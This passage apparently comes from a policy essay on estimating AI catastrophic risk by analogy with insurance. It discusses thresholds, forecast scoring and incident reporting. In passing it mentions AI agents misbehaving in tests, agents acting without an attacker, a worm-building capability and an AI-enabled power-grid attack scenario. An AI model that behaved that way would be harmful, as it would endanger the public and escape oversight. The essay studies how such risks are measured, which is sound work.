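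Critics reply that a precise-looking number can lead people to trust it more than the evidence justifies. Righetti reviews a long debate about whether analysts should quantify terrorism at all. Some participants preferred a "semi-quantitative" approach, which combines numbers with qualitative judgment. Two researchers used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Halstead and Righetti accept that estimates of deeply uncertain risks can give a misleading sense of precision.

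Thresholds make the problem worse, because whether the capability crosses one depends on how the threshold is defined and whose median is used. Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, and treats that amount as the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths, or about $53 billion at the same $8.75 million per life, which falls short of Righetti's figure. But the framework itself sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both medians would meet the test for deaths, and neither would clearly meet the one for economic damage. Both medians also have very wide ranges.

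Insurance regulators set thresholds on weak evidence. The pandemic rule in Solvency II, for example, came from a study that the supervisors knew was incomplete. Its rough number was still useful because capital held against one disaster can pay for another. A threshold for releasing an AI system lacks this flexibility. If it is too low, people lose a useful product, and if it is too high, they face a danger that the rule was meant to prevent.

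The record therefore supports using numerical estimates of AI risk to compare scenarios, find gaps and decide what to measure next. It gives little support to a rule that treats an estimated loss of $99 billion differently from one of $101 billion. A developer or regulator could still adopt a threshold as a precaution, but should explain that it is a policy choice and show how the decision would change across the whole range of estimates.

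### Where the comparison with insurance fails

AI changes much faster than the perils insurers usually model. Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks AI can complete by the time a human expert needs for them. For models released since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months, or grown more than fourfold a year. If only the last year resembles present conditions, a year without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about three a year. Estimates can also become outdated quickly. In GovAI's survey, the median expert expected the worm-building capability in the early 2030s, but by July 2026 Halstead and Righetti thought that date already looked too late.

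Exposure to AI is changing too, whereas most of the houses a hurricane modeler counts will still be there next year. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, describes a study of the annual reports of 91 large US companies, in which the share that named AI and other new technology as a risk rose from 40% in 2019 to 69% in 2026. Companies may also connect AI to payments or machinery between policy renewals, which changes the possible loss even if the AI system stays the same.

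Some possible harms are too large for any insurer to cover. The same study, by Swiss Re and the London School of Economics, concludes that extreme cyber losses exceed what private companies can bear. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes an attack on the US power grid that would cut off power to about 100 million people for a week, ten thousand times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. An insurer can ignore damage above a policy's limit, but a government can't. Neither an insurer's capital nor a backstop like the one for terrorism insurance would help much after a disaster that killed a large share of humanity.

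AI modelers may have an advantage over insurance modelers because a developer can run the same test thousands of times, while nobody can rerun a hurricane season. Computer logs can also record what an AI agent did in far more detail than investigators usually have about a terrorist plot. The agents in the Hugging Face case sent more than 70,000 messages and files. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood staff worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and reproduces their statement about what OpenAI redacted.

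This evidence could reduce uncertainty about what AI can do and how often it misbehaves in tests. It is less useful for estimating real-world damage, as the gap between the virology test and the laboratory trial showed. Developers also control most of the logs, so the public record depends on what they choose to release.

### How to report an estimate

A useful forecast has a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before July 1, 2026, and 67 people made forecasts. The rule can matter as much as the date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. Days after the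 survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

Forecasters should also predict some events that happen often enough to test their accuracy. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. At a constant rate, that is about 4% a year, so even if the forecast is right, there is an 82% chance of no such event in the next five years. Their forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI are easier to check because the FBI publishes a total every year.

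| Reported US cybercrime losses ($ billion) | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | 25 | 46 |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | 31 | 70 |
| Continuation of 2022–2025 growth | About 27 | More than 85 |

The last row extends the rise from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. By 2031 this simple trend exceeds even the experts' median for rapid AI progress, so a forecaster who expects AI to increase cybercrime should explain why growth would otherwise slow. The experts' figures also depend on how AI progresses through 2030, so when the FBI publishes its total for 2026, nobody will know for certain which of the two forecasts to score. Forecasters could avoid this by adding an estimate that does not depend on a scenario.

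Each estimate needs a range and an explanation of what the range covers. SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, which an insurer could easily mistake for the spread of losses from year to year. For rare disasters, an exceedance curve would be more informative than an average. When experts disagree, their separate answers are worth publishing along with the median.

Developers could report near misses with the number of tests or hours of use over which they occurred. They should count linked incidents as one event and use the same definition every year. The 2026 Swiss Re study cites a record 362 incidents reported in the AI Incident Database, but we can't tell from this count whether AI became safer or more dangerous per use without knowing how much people used it.

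Authors should also list the event types and losses they left out, next to the headline number. For SaferAI's nine scenarios, that list would include worms, accidental failures, AI agents acting without an attacker, and new defenses. Insurers would need to state separately which policies they assumed would pay.

Someone other than the author should then score the forecasts, using the original published version. Most tests of terrorism and cyber models came from the firms that sold the models. The laboratory trial was more independent, because Active Site produced the result and the Forecasting Research Institute had collected the predictions beforehand. The experienced forecasters predicted 16% success with AI, while the virologists predicted 40%. The groups were small, but expertise in the subject did not guarantee a good forecast.

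Scoring many modest forecasts can reveal overconfidence much sooner than waiting for a catastrophe. If a group publishes 20 independent forecasts with accurate 90% ranges, about two outcomes should fall outside their ranges, and there is only about a 4% chance that five or more will. A group could score forecasts of test results, incident counts and reported losses within a year or two. Too many misses would be a good reason to distrust its estimate of a 1-in-200-year disaster, though a good score would not prove that estimate correct.
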